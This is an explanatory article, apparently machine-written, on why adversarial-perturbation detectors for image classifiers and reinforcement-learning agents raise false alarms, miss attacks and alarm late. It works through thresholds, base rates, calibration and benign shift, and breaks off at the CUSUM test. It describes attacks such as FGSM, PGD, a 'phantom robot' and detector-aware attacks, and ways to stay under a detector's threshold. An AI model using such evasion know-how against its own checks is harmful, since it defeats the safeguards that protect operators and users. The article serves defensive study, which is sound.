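# Limitations of adversarial-perturbation detectors: false positives, detection latency and unknown attack types

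## What an observation-only detector does

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change, usually a small one, to the input of a machine-learning system, meant to make the system err. Researchers first studied such changes on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes. Changing the pixels in a way that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier report the wrong class with high confidence. Robot controllers and game-playing agents have the same weakness when they use a neural network to read their inputs. An adversarial-perturbation detector is a second program that checks the incoming data and raises an alarm when the data look altered. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a semi-autonomous machine could respond to the alarm by switching off its autonomy and calling a human.

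Detectors of this kind do well in many published tests but have persistent faults. They flag clean inputs, often raise the alarm late, and miss attacks that are brief or that differ from those available to their designers. Tracing an input from the attacker to the alarm explains most of these faults.

### The attacker, the score and the threshold

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera frame or a list of joint angles and speeds. Its policy, here a neural network, turns the observation into an action. The action changes the world, and the agent then receives the next observation and a number called the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the total reward per episode.

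The observation may differ from the true state of the world, and the attacker exploits that difference. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that perturbing an observation doesn't change the true state, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the action the policy picks. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts perturbed observations among the most studied attacks on agents.

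An attacker who could replace the observation with anything would always win, so researchers impose a budget. Take four sensor readings, (0.50, −1.20, 0.08, 2.00), and an altered copy, (0.55, −1.13, 0.08, 1.95). The changes are 0.05, 0.07, 0 and −0.05. The largest-change norm, also called the max-norm or ℓ∞, keeps only the size of the biggest one:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| = 0.07

Under a budget of ε = 0.1, the attacker may submit this copy, and could even change all four readings by 0.1 at once. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes whether raising or lowering each reading would increase the system's error, then moves every reading by ε in that direction.

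Researchers still dispute why such small steps do so much damage. Metzen and colleagues summarise one explanation, which is that the steps add up across a neuron's inputs. A neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so with 10,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 10. They also record the objection that the neuron's normal activation grows with the number of inputs too, so the shift need not grow relative to that activation.

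An observation-only detector receives only the current observation or the sequence of observations so far. It has no access to the true state, rewards or actions. It computes a score from its input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that its designer fixed beforehand. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether an attack is present and whether the detector raises an alarm.

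| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked input | True positive (TP) | Miss, or false negative (FN) |
| Clean input | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, FP / (FP + TN). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, TP / (TP + FN). An "input" can be one step, one episode or one batch of images, and the same detector has a different FPR for each, so an FPR is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated.

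The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) both depend on the threshold. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three attacked inputs score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.25 catches every attack but flags one clean input (TPR 1, FPR 1/3). A threshold of 0.45 flags no clean inputs but misses one attack (TPR 2/3, FPR 0). No threshold classifies all six correctly, because the clean input at 0.4 scores higher than the attacked input at 0.3.

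The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this overlap without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, the attacked input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Even with a high AUROC, someone still has to choose a threshold using some set of data.

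### Three designs

Metzen and colleagues trained their detector on labelled attacks. They started with a trained image classifier, 91.3% accurate on the small pictures of the CIFAR10 dataset, and generated an attacked copy of each training picture. They then attached a small network that reads the classifier's intermediate features and estimates the probability of an attack. Training pushes this estimate towards 0 for the originals and towards 1 for the copies, while the classifier's own weights stay fixed. The detector is still observation-only because the intermediate features depend on the picture alone. It can learn patterns too faint for a person to see, but only those present in its labelled examples. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained against one attack also caught similar and weaker ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether the detector would catch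 a dissimilar or stronger attack.

A designer who has no attacks to train on, or doesn't trust the ones available, can model normal inputs instead and flag whatever departs from them. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for faults such as corrupted sensors and altered dynamics, describe several ways to build such a model. The plainest is the Mahalanobis distance,

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

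where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of clean data and λI is a small term that keeps the inversion stable. It measures how far an input lies from the average and counts a deviation more heavily in directions where clean data hardly vary. An autoencoder takes another route. It compresses the input to a short code, rebuilds the input from the code, and uses the size of the rebuilding error as the score. The bet is that a network with practice only on normal inputs will rebuild abnormal ones badly. It doesn't always pay off: Mittag and colleagues list as the autoencoder's main limitation that it can rebuild some abnormal inputs too well, in which case the score stays low.

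The remaining design predicts the system's next input and compares the prediction with the input that arrives. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built such a detector for agents that play Atari games. A neural network predicts the next frame from the last few frames and actions. The detector then runs the agent's policy on both the predicted frame and the received frame, which gives two sets of action probabilities. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the predicted frame gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for up, down and stay, and the received frame gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the score is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. Comparing action probabilities rather than pixels makes sense here because the attacker wants to change the action and may barely change the pixels.

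Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames per game and tested it on five games, with a 50% chance of attack at every step and a limit of 0.003 on the change to any pixel. Their detector compared favourably with three others that look at a single frame, one of them an autoencoder. The test favoured their detector because the attacker knew the policy but not the detector, and because only attacks that changed the agent's action were counted. The method also depends on an accurate predictor. In Pong, less accurate predictors gave worse detection, and Lin and colleagues expected difficulty in the open physical world, where the next frame is much harder to predict.

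Visual foresight isn't strictly observation-only, because its predictor also needs the past actions. Other detectors depart further from observation-only detection. AD³, from *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), monitors only the sequence of actions. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for robot arms that is similar to visual foresight. It uses the joint positions and recent actions to compute where the gripper should appear in the camera image and how it should move, then checks the image against that. They use the extra data because a nearly static picture may mean that the arm is pausing or that the camera feed has frozen, and the picture alone isn't enough to tell which.

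The benefit of such information depends on its kind. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares a detector that models how observations follow one another with an otherwise identical one that also receives the actions. Across six simulated environments with faults rather than attacks, adding the actions raised the AUROC by only 0.010.

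An independent sensor can improve detection far more. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) studies networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. One of its attacks inserts a second, natural-looking robot arm into the camera view. On one set of tasks, this "phantom robot" cut the success rate of the model OpenVLA from 78% to 6%. Of five detectors that used vision alone, four had an average AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 on this attack, which is close to chance, and the best reached 0.78. A detector that also read the joint sensors, and could therefore work out where the real arm was, reached 0.97. This detector assumes that nobody has tampered with the joint sensors.

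### One system from input to alarm

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) built a model of normal inputs for five simulated robots. Observations ranged from 11 numbers for Hopper, the smallest robot, to 376 for Humanoid, the largest. Each robot had one policy trained with TD3, which always gives the same action for the same observation, and one trained with PPO, which draws its action from a probability distribution. The perturbation budget ε ranged from 0.075 to 0.15, depending on the robot.

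Xiong and colleagues trained their detector only on clean data. They let the finished policies run undisturbed and recorded 10,000 sequences of 1,000 observations for each of the three smaller robots and 20,000 for each of the other two. They used these sequences to train a recurrent autoencoder, which has a memory that carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. The encoder turns the sequence into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, a random draw from that distribution serves as the code, and the decoder rebuilds the current observation from the code and its own memory. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes codes that stray from a reference distribution. After enough sequences, the network closely rebuilds observations from an undisturbed robot, but it isn't trained to rebuild any others.

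In use, the score at step t is the largest error in any single coordinate, and the alarm rule is

maxᵢ |oₜ,ᵢ − o′ₜ,ᵢ| > C,

where oₜ is the received observation, o′ₜ the rebuilt one and C the threshold. With invented numbers: the robot receives (0.50, −1.20, 0.08), the autoencoder returns (0.52, −1.17, 0.09), and the score is 0.03. An attacker then shifts the readings to (0.58, −1.28, 0.00). The autoencoder, which has learned how these readings normally go together, returns (0.53, −1.18, 0.07), and the score rises to 0.10. With C = 0.06 the second observation sets off the alarm and the first does not. Taking the largest error and not the average means that one badly rebuilt reading is enough, even among 376. That helps against an attack on a single sensor, and it also means that a single noisy sensor can cause a false alarm.

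Xiong and colleagues chose C to bring the share of misses close to zero, and then to maximize the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the TPR and the precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Both measures require attacked data, so the threshold depends on sample attacks even though the autoencoder trains on clean sequences. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues set thresholds without sample attacks, using clean episodes held out from the training data.

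Schott and colleagues describe detection as a way to skip altered observations, which suits a system that can briefly go without acting. A running robot can't, so Xiong and colleagues added a denoiser, a second recurrent autoencoder that estimates the true observation from the altered one. When the detector raises an alarm, the policy receives the denoiser's estimate; otherwise it receives the observation unchanged. The denoiser does need attacked examples for training, but Xiong and colleagues made them offline by perturbing recorded observations, which didn't require a robot to fall.

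They tested four attacks:

- The opposite attack pushes the policy's action as far as it can from the action on the clean observation.
- The Q-function attack uses an estimate of future reward and looks for the perturbation whose resulting action has the lowest estimate.
- The optimal attack trains a second policy whose whole task is to choose damaging perturbations.
- The enchanting attack plans a harmful sequence of actions and then perturbs the observations so that the robot carries it out.

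Only the opposite and Q-function attacks supplied training data for the denoiser. In all four cases the attacker acted only at steps where the estimated future reward was already low, such as when the robot was about to fall.

The least accurate of the ten detectors was right on 95% of steps in clean runs. Every error on clean data is a false positive, so its FPR was 5% per step, or about 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps. These false alarms did little harm, and the robots kept 91 to 100% of their clean reward with the defence in place. This was largely because of the denoiser, which meant that a false alarm gave the robot only one slightly inaccurate observation. If each alarm had stopped the robot instead, the same 5% FPR would have been intolerable.

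Under attack, the F1 score exceeded 0.94 and the miss rate stayed below 4% in all but two cases. The exceptions were the PPO policy of Hopper under the opposite attack (F1 of 0.82) and under the optimal attack (0.88). The detector missed 0% and 1% of the attacked steps in these cases, so the lower F1 scores came mainly from false alarms. Calculated from the F1 scores and miss rates, about 31% and 21% of the alarms were false (precision of about 0.69 and 0.79).

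Good detection didn't always restore the reward. The table shows two cases where the defence worked well and two where it recovered much less of the reward.

| Robot and policy | Attack | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | No attack, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d, TD3 | Optimal | 187 | 4,772 | 4,712 |
| Hopper, TD3 | Optimal | 267 | 2,814 | 3,506 |
| Humanoid, PPO | Enchanting | 396 | 1,695 | 4,429 |
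| Ant, PPO | Q-function | −157 | 1,042 | 5,538 |

In the last row, the defended robot earned under a fifth of its normal reward, although the detector missed fewer than 4% of the attacked steps. Most of that loss probably came from the denoiser's estimates after the alarm. Xiong and colleagues also compared their system with ATLA, a method that trains the policy itself under attack. Their system earned more reward than ATLA in six of the ten combinations of robot and policy when averaged over the four attacks, and in nine of the ten on clean runs.

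These 2022 results assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues also tested a detector-aware attack, which targeted the policy and denoiser together and included a term meant to avoid triggering the detector. The defended reward fell by 28% in the worst case, which was Ant with its TD3 policy under the opposite attack. It rose in 23 of the 40 combinations, once by 63%.

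Xiong and colleagues interpret the increases in reward as a sign that it is hard to fool the policy and the detector at once. But an informed attacker can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so a rise in reward means that the search for a better perturbation failed. A more capable search might well do more than 28% damage. The formulas in their appendix give some support to this, because they have the attacker push the detector's reconstruction away from the clean observation, which is not the same as lowering the score that triggers the alarm.

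### Where such a system can fail

A detector can only use the information it receives. If an altered observation looks like one the robot could have received anyway, as the phantom arm nearly does, the autoencoder has little basis for flagging it. The clean sequences in the training data define what counts as normal, so a worn joint or a new floor may look like an attack. If the designer uses sample attacks, the detector becomes specific to the kinds they represent. The threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks, and the right balance depends on what happens after an alarm.

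When observations arrive over time rather than as single images, a detector may need several altered observations before its score crosses the threshold, and the agent acts on each of them. An attacker who stops early enough may never trigger the detector. An attacker who knows the score and the threshold can also search for perturbations that keep the score below the threshold.

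## Why clean inputs are flagged

Clean inputs vary, so their detector scores vary, and a few will exceed almost any threshold low enough to catch attacks. A designer therefore accepts some false positive rate (FPR) and sets the threshold to match. A rate that looks small can produce a hundred false alarms for every attack detected, and the rate in use can be several times the chosen rate.

### Setting a threshold from clean scores

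Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, set the threshold by a rule that needs no attacked data. The designer collects the scores of n clean inputs that had no part in building the detector and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a target FPR of α, the threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 clean scores and a target of 5%, k is 95, so the 95th lowest score becomes the threshold. A new clean input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it causes an alarm only if it takes one of the top five. Its chance of causing a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

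This argument assumes that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Scores from independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but scores from summer calibration pictures and winter camera frames generally aren't.

Even with exchangeable scores, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, and a single small set can give a higher rate. Yun and colleagues measured this on CIFAR10 by drawing 100 calibration sets of each size. With 100 pictures per set, the FPR on other clean pictures averaged 5.25%, but one set in twenty gave about 8.3% or more. With 2,500 pictures per set, that 8.3% fell to 5.8%.

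A small calibration set also limits how low the target false-positive rate can be. With 100 scores and a target of 0.5%, the threshold should be the 101st lowest score, which doesn't exist. The rule then sets the threshold to infinity, so the detector never raises an alarm. In general, a target of α needs scores from at least 1/α − 1 clean inputs.

Some published thresholds were tuned on the test data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences and lists this among the common mistakes. A threshold chosen that way fits the test sample, so the reported error rates are too low.

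### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that the threshold is sound and the FPR really is 1%. Whether an alarm deserves belief also depends on π, the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)).

Suppose one input in 10,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacked inputs and flags 1% of clean ones. In a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacked inputs and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms would be real. Catching every attack would raise this only to 0.99%, because nearly all the alarms come from clean inputs. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%.

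Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about programs that look for intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to it because he found that the field had largely forgotten it, and he calculated how many analysts the false alarms would require. His example is a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts at any moment and about 148,000 over four shifts. Erbacher acknowledges that judging every packet separately is close to the worst case, but moderate changes to the assumptions wouldn't make the staffing practicable.

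Published tests can hide the problem because they contain far too many attacks. Erbacher cites a dataset in which 40% of the examples are attacks. On a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has an F1 score of 0.97. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, its F1 score is 0.02. The AUROC is the same in both cases, since it compares one attacked input with one clean input regardless of how common each is. Arp and colleagues show this with artificial data that has one positive example per hundred negatives, where the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is low.

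Papers also use the term "false alarm rate" inconsistently. Erbacher found that some use it for the share of clean inputs flagged, some for the share of alarms that are false, and some for the share of attacks missed. For the detector in the example, these rates are 1%, 99% and 5% respectively.

The weakest part of the calculation is the value of π. One in 10,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows how often attackers will alter a given robot's inputs. Attacks may also be clustered. Most robots may never face one, while an attacker who reaches a robot may alter hundreds of consecutive observations. If so, a detector can use the clustering by judging many inputs together.

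Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this for images in *USAD*. Their detector compares a batch of incoming pictures with a reference set of clean ones and makes a single decision about the batch. With a target FPR of 5% per batch, it caught nearly every batch of 50 pictures when all 50 had been attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps within the budget. When only 1% of the pictures in batches of 1,000 were attacked, the detector flagged 6.7% of the batches, barely more than the 5% it might flag with no attack. Batching therefore helps little against rare attacks unless they arrive together.

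### False alarms per step and per episode

An agent gives its detector a fresh chance to err at every step. If the FPR is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean episode of 500 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

The average episode contains five false alarms. The average run length to a false alarm, the mean number of clean steps until the detector first raises one, is 1/0.01 = 100 steps, or five seconds for a controller that takes 20 steps a second.

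To reduce the chance of a false alarm to 1% per episode, the designer needs a rate p per step such that (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.99, which gives p ≈ 0.00002, or one false alarm in 50,000 steps. By the calibration rule above, setting this threshold takes at least 49,999 clean scores. Checking the rate takes more data. If the true rate were 0.00002, the probability of seeing no alarm in N independent clean steps would be (1 − 0.00002)ᴺ, which falls to 5% at N ≈ 150,000. The designer therefore needs about 150,000 steps without an alarm to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.00002.

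Consecutive scores are rarely independent, however. Two camera frames a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so an autoencoder that reconstructs one badly will probably reconstruct the next badly too. False alarms therefore come in clusters. The average number per episode stays at five, but fewer episodes contain any.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that scores are constant within each block of steps and independent between blocks, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1% per step.

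| Steps per block | Independent decisions per episode | Chance of a false alarm in a clean episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 39.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0% |

The same false positive rate per step can mean a false alarm in nearly every episode or in one episode out of a hundred. Converting the per-step rate to a per-episode rate requires knowing how the scores are correlated, so a test of an agent's detector should measure both rates.

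Correlation also weakens the evidence from 150,000 steps without an alarm. With blocks of ten, they amount to only 15,000 independent decisions, and confirming a rate of 0.00002 per step would take about 1.5 million steps. The goal of 1% per episode is easier to check, because the designer can count episodes directly. About 300 clean episodes without an alarm are enough for 95% confidence, however strongly the steps within each episode are correlated. That is again 150,000 steps, but the calculation now assumes only that the episodes are independent of each other, which may not hold if all 300 were recorded in one room on one afternoon.

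Some clean inputs can also be more prone to false alarms than others. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) examined this in particle physics, where networks sort the products of collisions. No attacker threatens such data, so the researchers use adversarial perturbations to estimate how badly a network could go wrong because of errors in the simulated data that physicists' usual checks would miss. They trained ten detectors separately and counted how many flagged each clean event. If every clean event had the same chance of a false alarm, the counts would follow a binomial distribution. The number of clean events flagged by two, three or four detectors was significantly higher than that distribution predicts.

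Some clean events therefore resemble attacked ones even after retraining. If the same holds for agents, a robot that keeps encountering such an input, such as a particular patch of reflective floor, will keep setting off false alarms there, and a replacement detector trained the same way may do no better.

### Harmless changes that raise the score

All these calculations assume that the detector's FPR is the one its designer set. A benign shift, such as a new camera, fog or a noisier sensor, can change the detector's scores on clean inputs while the threshold stays the same.

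A harmless change that raises detector scores increases the false positive rate (FPR) by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the change adds 1 to every score. A threshold set for an FPR of 5% then gives 26%, about five times as much, and one set for 1% gives 9%. A threshold set for 0.00002 per step gives about 0.00095, nearly 50 times as much. If the steps are independent, this raises the chance of a false alarm in a 500-step episode from 1% to about 38%.

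Yun and colleagues measured such shifts on a detector that is built from a classifier's own layers and combines two scores. The first depends on how badly small networks rebuild the classifier's earlier features from its last ones. The second measures how much the classifier's output changes under slight learned alterations of the picture, relative to the change in its features. The detector converts each score to its position among clean scores, expresses that as a distance from the middle, and adds the squares. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as much as unusually high ones, so a harmless change that pushes clean pictures' scores towards either extreme can cause false alarms.

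With a threshold set for an FPR of 5% per image, weak random noise did not push the FPR above that level. It was 4.77% at a noise magnitude of 4/255 (4 of the 255 steps of pixel brightness) and 4.46% at 8/255, but rose to 17.51% at 32/255. With a stricter threshold set for 1%, the strong noise raised the FPR by a larger factor, to 12.38%. Yun and colleagues kept only images whose predicted class the noise had left unchanged.

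A second experiment covered five other changes, again with a target FPR of 5%. The last column gives the FPR after resetting the threshold on clean pictures with the same change.

| Harmless change | FPR per image, original threshold | FPR per image, reset threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
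| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The spread in the middle column is more important than any single entry. A change in brightness, which a person would notice at once, hardly affects this detector, while pixelation causes it to flag most pictures. The detector's response depends on whether the change affects the quantities used to compute its score, and a designer can't judge that by looking at the pictures.

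Shifts much subtler than pixelation can also cause false positives. Zhou and colleagues tested the two components of their batch detector on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of ordinary pictures in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The target false-positive rate was 5%. The component that compares the spread of the classifier's features in the batch and in the reference set flagged 9.75% of the harmless batches. The component that compares how the features respond to small random noise flagged 7.77%. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining the two components but give no figure for the combined detector.

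A permutation test sets the threshold by mixing the reference pictures with the incoming ones, splitting them at random many times, and recording how large a difference arises by chance. This guarantees the false-positive rate only if both groups come from the same distribution. Larger batches don't fix this problem and can make it worse. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with enough pictures, each component will detect any difference in the quantity it measures, however small, whether it comes from an attack or is harmless.

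Bechtle and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they trained their detectors only on simulated events and then applied them to real collisions that the CMS experiment at CERN recorded in 2012. At strict settings, about 80% of the clean simulated events passed, and on average nearly the same share of real events did. The ten detectors differed more from one another on real data, which matters to anyone who installs just one of them. An 80% pass rate also means an FPR of about 20% per event, so the error rate was already high before the move to real data.

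Other reports that detectors rarely mistake harmless changes for attacks need a close look at what the researchers counted. Yun and colleagues measured how sharply a change to a picture grows from one layer of the classifier to the next. This growth exceeded a limit at one or more layers for 3.6% of harmlessly altered pictures and 87.5% of attacked ones, averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. The harmless alterations were cropping, mirroring and random noise. Yun and colleagues had derived the limit from those same three alterations, which largely explains the low rate.

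Their analysis also shows how much the rate of false positives depends on the calibration data. They combined the layer measurement with the output-stability score and, using only noisy pictures, set a threshold that would flag 5% of them. The same threshold flagged 65.6% of cropped pictures and 54.3% of mirrored ones. This version could not be deployed as a detector, because the layer measurement requires the unaltered original of every picture.

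Researchers disagree on which changes are harmless. Yun and colleagues treat Gaussian blur as a benign shift. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) count blur and rotation among the attacks on their quantization-based detector, so flagging a blurred picture raises its detection rate. A detector that scores well under that definition may also flag harmless images from a robot with a dirty lens.

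### What a false alarm costs

In the example with one attack in 10,000 inputs, the detector raised about 105 false alarms for each real one. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the harm prevented by stopping one attack outweighs the burden of responding to 105 false alarms. A detector can therefore be acceptable even when fewer than 1% of its alarms are real, provided that responding takes little effort and an attack would be disastrous.

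Stopping is the most disruptive response for a machine in motion. Metzen and colleagues suggest switching off autonomy and calling a human. If each step independently had a 1% false-positive rate, this would interrupt a clean run after 100 steps on average, and fewer than 1% of clean 500-step episodes would finish.

Switching to a fallback, such as a slower controller that doesn't rely on the camera, reduces performance until the normal policy resumes control. If each alarm triggers the fallback for 20 steps and the detector is idle during that time, the robot alternates between about 100 steps of normal operation and 20 steps of fallback, so it spends about a sixth of its time in the fallback even without an attack. Shorter handovers reduce the performance loss, but they return control sooner to a policy that may still be under attack.

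A false alarm does much less harm when the system responds by denoising the observation, as the robots of Xiong and colleagues do. The only harm is then the error in one estimate, provided that the denoiser is accurate on clean observations.

Having a person check the alarms takes working time. A camera running at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so an FPR of 1% per frame means 720 false alarms. At Erbacher's rate of 12 network alerts an hour per person, a single camera would occupy 60 people. Checking a picture may well be quicker than checking a network alert, and one glance could settle a whole cluster of alarms. Still, Erbacher cautions against assuming that people can dismiss most false alarms at sight, which he found researchers claiming without testing.

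Image classifiers usually refuse pictures that the detector flags. Measurements by Yun and colleagues can be used to calculate how common attacks must be for this to reduce errors. Their undefended classifier correctly labelled 92.49% of clean pictures and 25.75% of pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method. With the detector set to an FPR of 1% per image, the system accepted and correctly labelled 91.77% of clean pictures, and it either refused or correctly labelled 71.43% of attacked ones. The detector therefore lowers the success rate by 0.72 percentage points on clean pictures and raises it by 45.68 on attacked ones, so the classifier makes fewer errors without it when less than about 1.6% of all pictures are attacked. At an FPR of 10%, this threshold rises to about 10%. The calculation treats refusing a clean picture as being as bad as mislabelling an attacked one, which few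 operators would accept, but it shows how easily false alarms can outweigh the detector's benefit when attacks are rare.

### Remedies and their price

The most direct way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold, but the detector can then miss many more attacks, as Yun and colleagues' figures for the fast gradient sign method show. The last column is calculated for one attacked picture in 10,000.

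| FPR per image | Attacks missed | False alarms per real alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.6% | 1,048 |
| 5% | 13.2% | 576 |
| 1% | 42.3% | 173 |

Cutting the FPR to a tenth of its value raises the share of missed attacks ninefold and still leaves 173 false alarms for each attack detected. Lowering the FPR causes fewer additional misses when attacks score far above clean inputs. At an FPR of 5%, the same detector missed only 0.7% of PGD attacks.

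Recalibration deals with benign shift by applying the threshold rule again to clean data from the new conditions. In the experiment with five harmless changes, it brought every FPR back to between 4.50% and 5.36%, even for pixelation. Where the original threshold had flagged 35% or 79% of clean pictures, the new one must be higher, so any attack that scores between the old and new thresholds now passes. Recalibration therefore adds misses if the change leaves attack scores where they were, though the loss may be small if the change raises them along with the clean scores. Yun and colleagues don't report the TPR after recalibration, so it is unclear which happened.

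Recalibration also needs data known to be clean. If an attacker had altered 5% of the new inputs and these had the highest scores, a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR would fall among the attack scores, above every clean one. The amount of data is less of an obstacle for images. In Yun and colleagues' layer analysis, 500 to 1,000 representative clean images brought the average FPR close to 5%. For an agent, 1,000 consecutive frames contain much less information than 1,000 separate images. One solution is to treat each clean episode as a single example and use its highest score. The rule then controls the FPR per episode directly, and a target of 1% needs at least 99 clean episodes.

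A designer who knows which changes to expect can calibrate the detector on them in advance. When Yun and colleagues calibrated their layer analysis on cropped, mirrored and noisy pictures together, the FPR on each kind of change stayed between 4.3% and 5.6%. Calibrating on cropped pictures alone had given an FPR of 27% on mirrored pictures and 22% on noisy ones. However, the wider definition of normal also raised the share of attacks missed from 3.9% to 11.6%.

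Zhou and colleagues lost much less detection when they raised the threshold of each component until it flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches. The components still caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the batches attacked with PGD. They propose testing whether a batch differs from the reference set by more than an acceptable amount, rather than whether it differs at all. This works when attacks change the measured quantity far more than harmless shifts do, as in their test, where every picture in an attacked batch carried the attack. The gap narrows when fewer pictures in the batch are attacked. With 80% clean pictures, their combined detector missed 65% of the batches even at the ordinary threshold, so there was little room to raise it. Neither approach prevents false positives caused by a harmless change that the designer didn't foresee.

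For an agent, the designer can also require several alarms in a row before responding. If false alarms are independent across steps and the FPR is 1% per step, the probability of three in a row is one in a million at any given point and about 0.05% over an episode of 500 steps. In theory, this is below the target of 1% per episode without any change to the threshold.

Requiring several consecutive alarms before responding helps much less when false alarms are clustered. In the model with blocks of ten identical scores, one flagged block produces ten alarms in a row, so the chance of a false response in an episode stays at 39.5%. To reduce it, the designer must first measure the clusters, then require more consecutive alarms than a typical cluster contains.

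Requiring three flags in a row also makes attacks harder to detect. If the detector flags each attacked step independently with 95% probability, it flags the first three in a row 86% of the time. With a TPR of 58%, as for the fast gradient sign method at an FPR of 1%, this falls to 19%. A longer attack gives the detector more chances, but the agent acts on altered observations in the meantime. Unless false alarms on neighbouring clean steps complete the run, the detector can't respond before the third attacked step, and it never responds to an attack that lasts only one or two steps.

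## Why alarms come late

An alarm comes some time after an attack starts because the computer needs time to calculate each score and the detector may need many observations before it has enough evidence. Faster hardware shortens the calculation but not the wait for observations.

### Time to compute a score

A controller that takes 20 steps a second has 50 milliseconds between one action and the next. If the detector computes its score in 10 milliseconds, the alarm can still stop the action that the altered observation would have caused. If it takes 120 milliseconds, two more observations arrive before the score is ready. A computer that can score only one observation at a time would have to skip two out of every three. Scoring observations in parallel would avoid the skipping, but each alarm would still come 120 milliseconds after the observation that caused it.

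Detectors designed for still pictures can need a lot of computation per picture. Kaul and colleagues calculate four Gromov–Wasserstein distances for each one, which compare the picture's neighborhood in two representations. They use an approximation because the exact calculation is infeasible for large problems. A website can hold an uploaded picture until the calculation finishes, but a moving robot can't wait, so its designer has to time the detector on the robot's own computer.

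Some detectors must wait for data, even if their computation is instant. Zhou and colleagues' batch detector evaluates 50 pictures together, and a camera running at 20 frames a second takes 2.5 seconds to supply them.

### Adding up weak evidence

A strong attack can push the score over the threshold in a single step, but a weak attack changes each observation so little that only many observations together reveal it. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, combines evidence from many observations.

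Take a sensor whose clean readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that an attack raises the mean to 1. For each reading x, the detector computes the log-likelihood ratio

L(x) = log(q₁(x) / q₀(x)),

where q₀ and q₁ are the probability densities of clean and attacked readings, and log is the natural logarithm. The ratio is positive if the reading is more likely under attack and negative if it is more likely without one. In this example it simplifies to x − 0.5. The detector adds each new value to a running sum and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

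Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + L(xₜ)).

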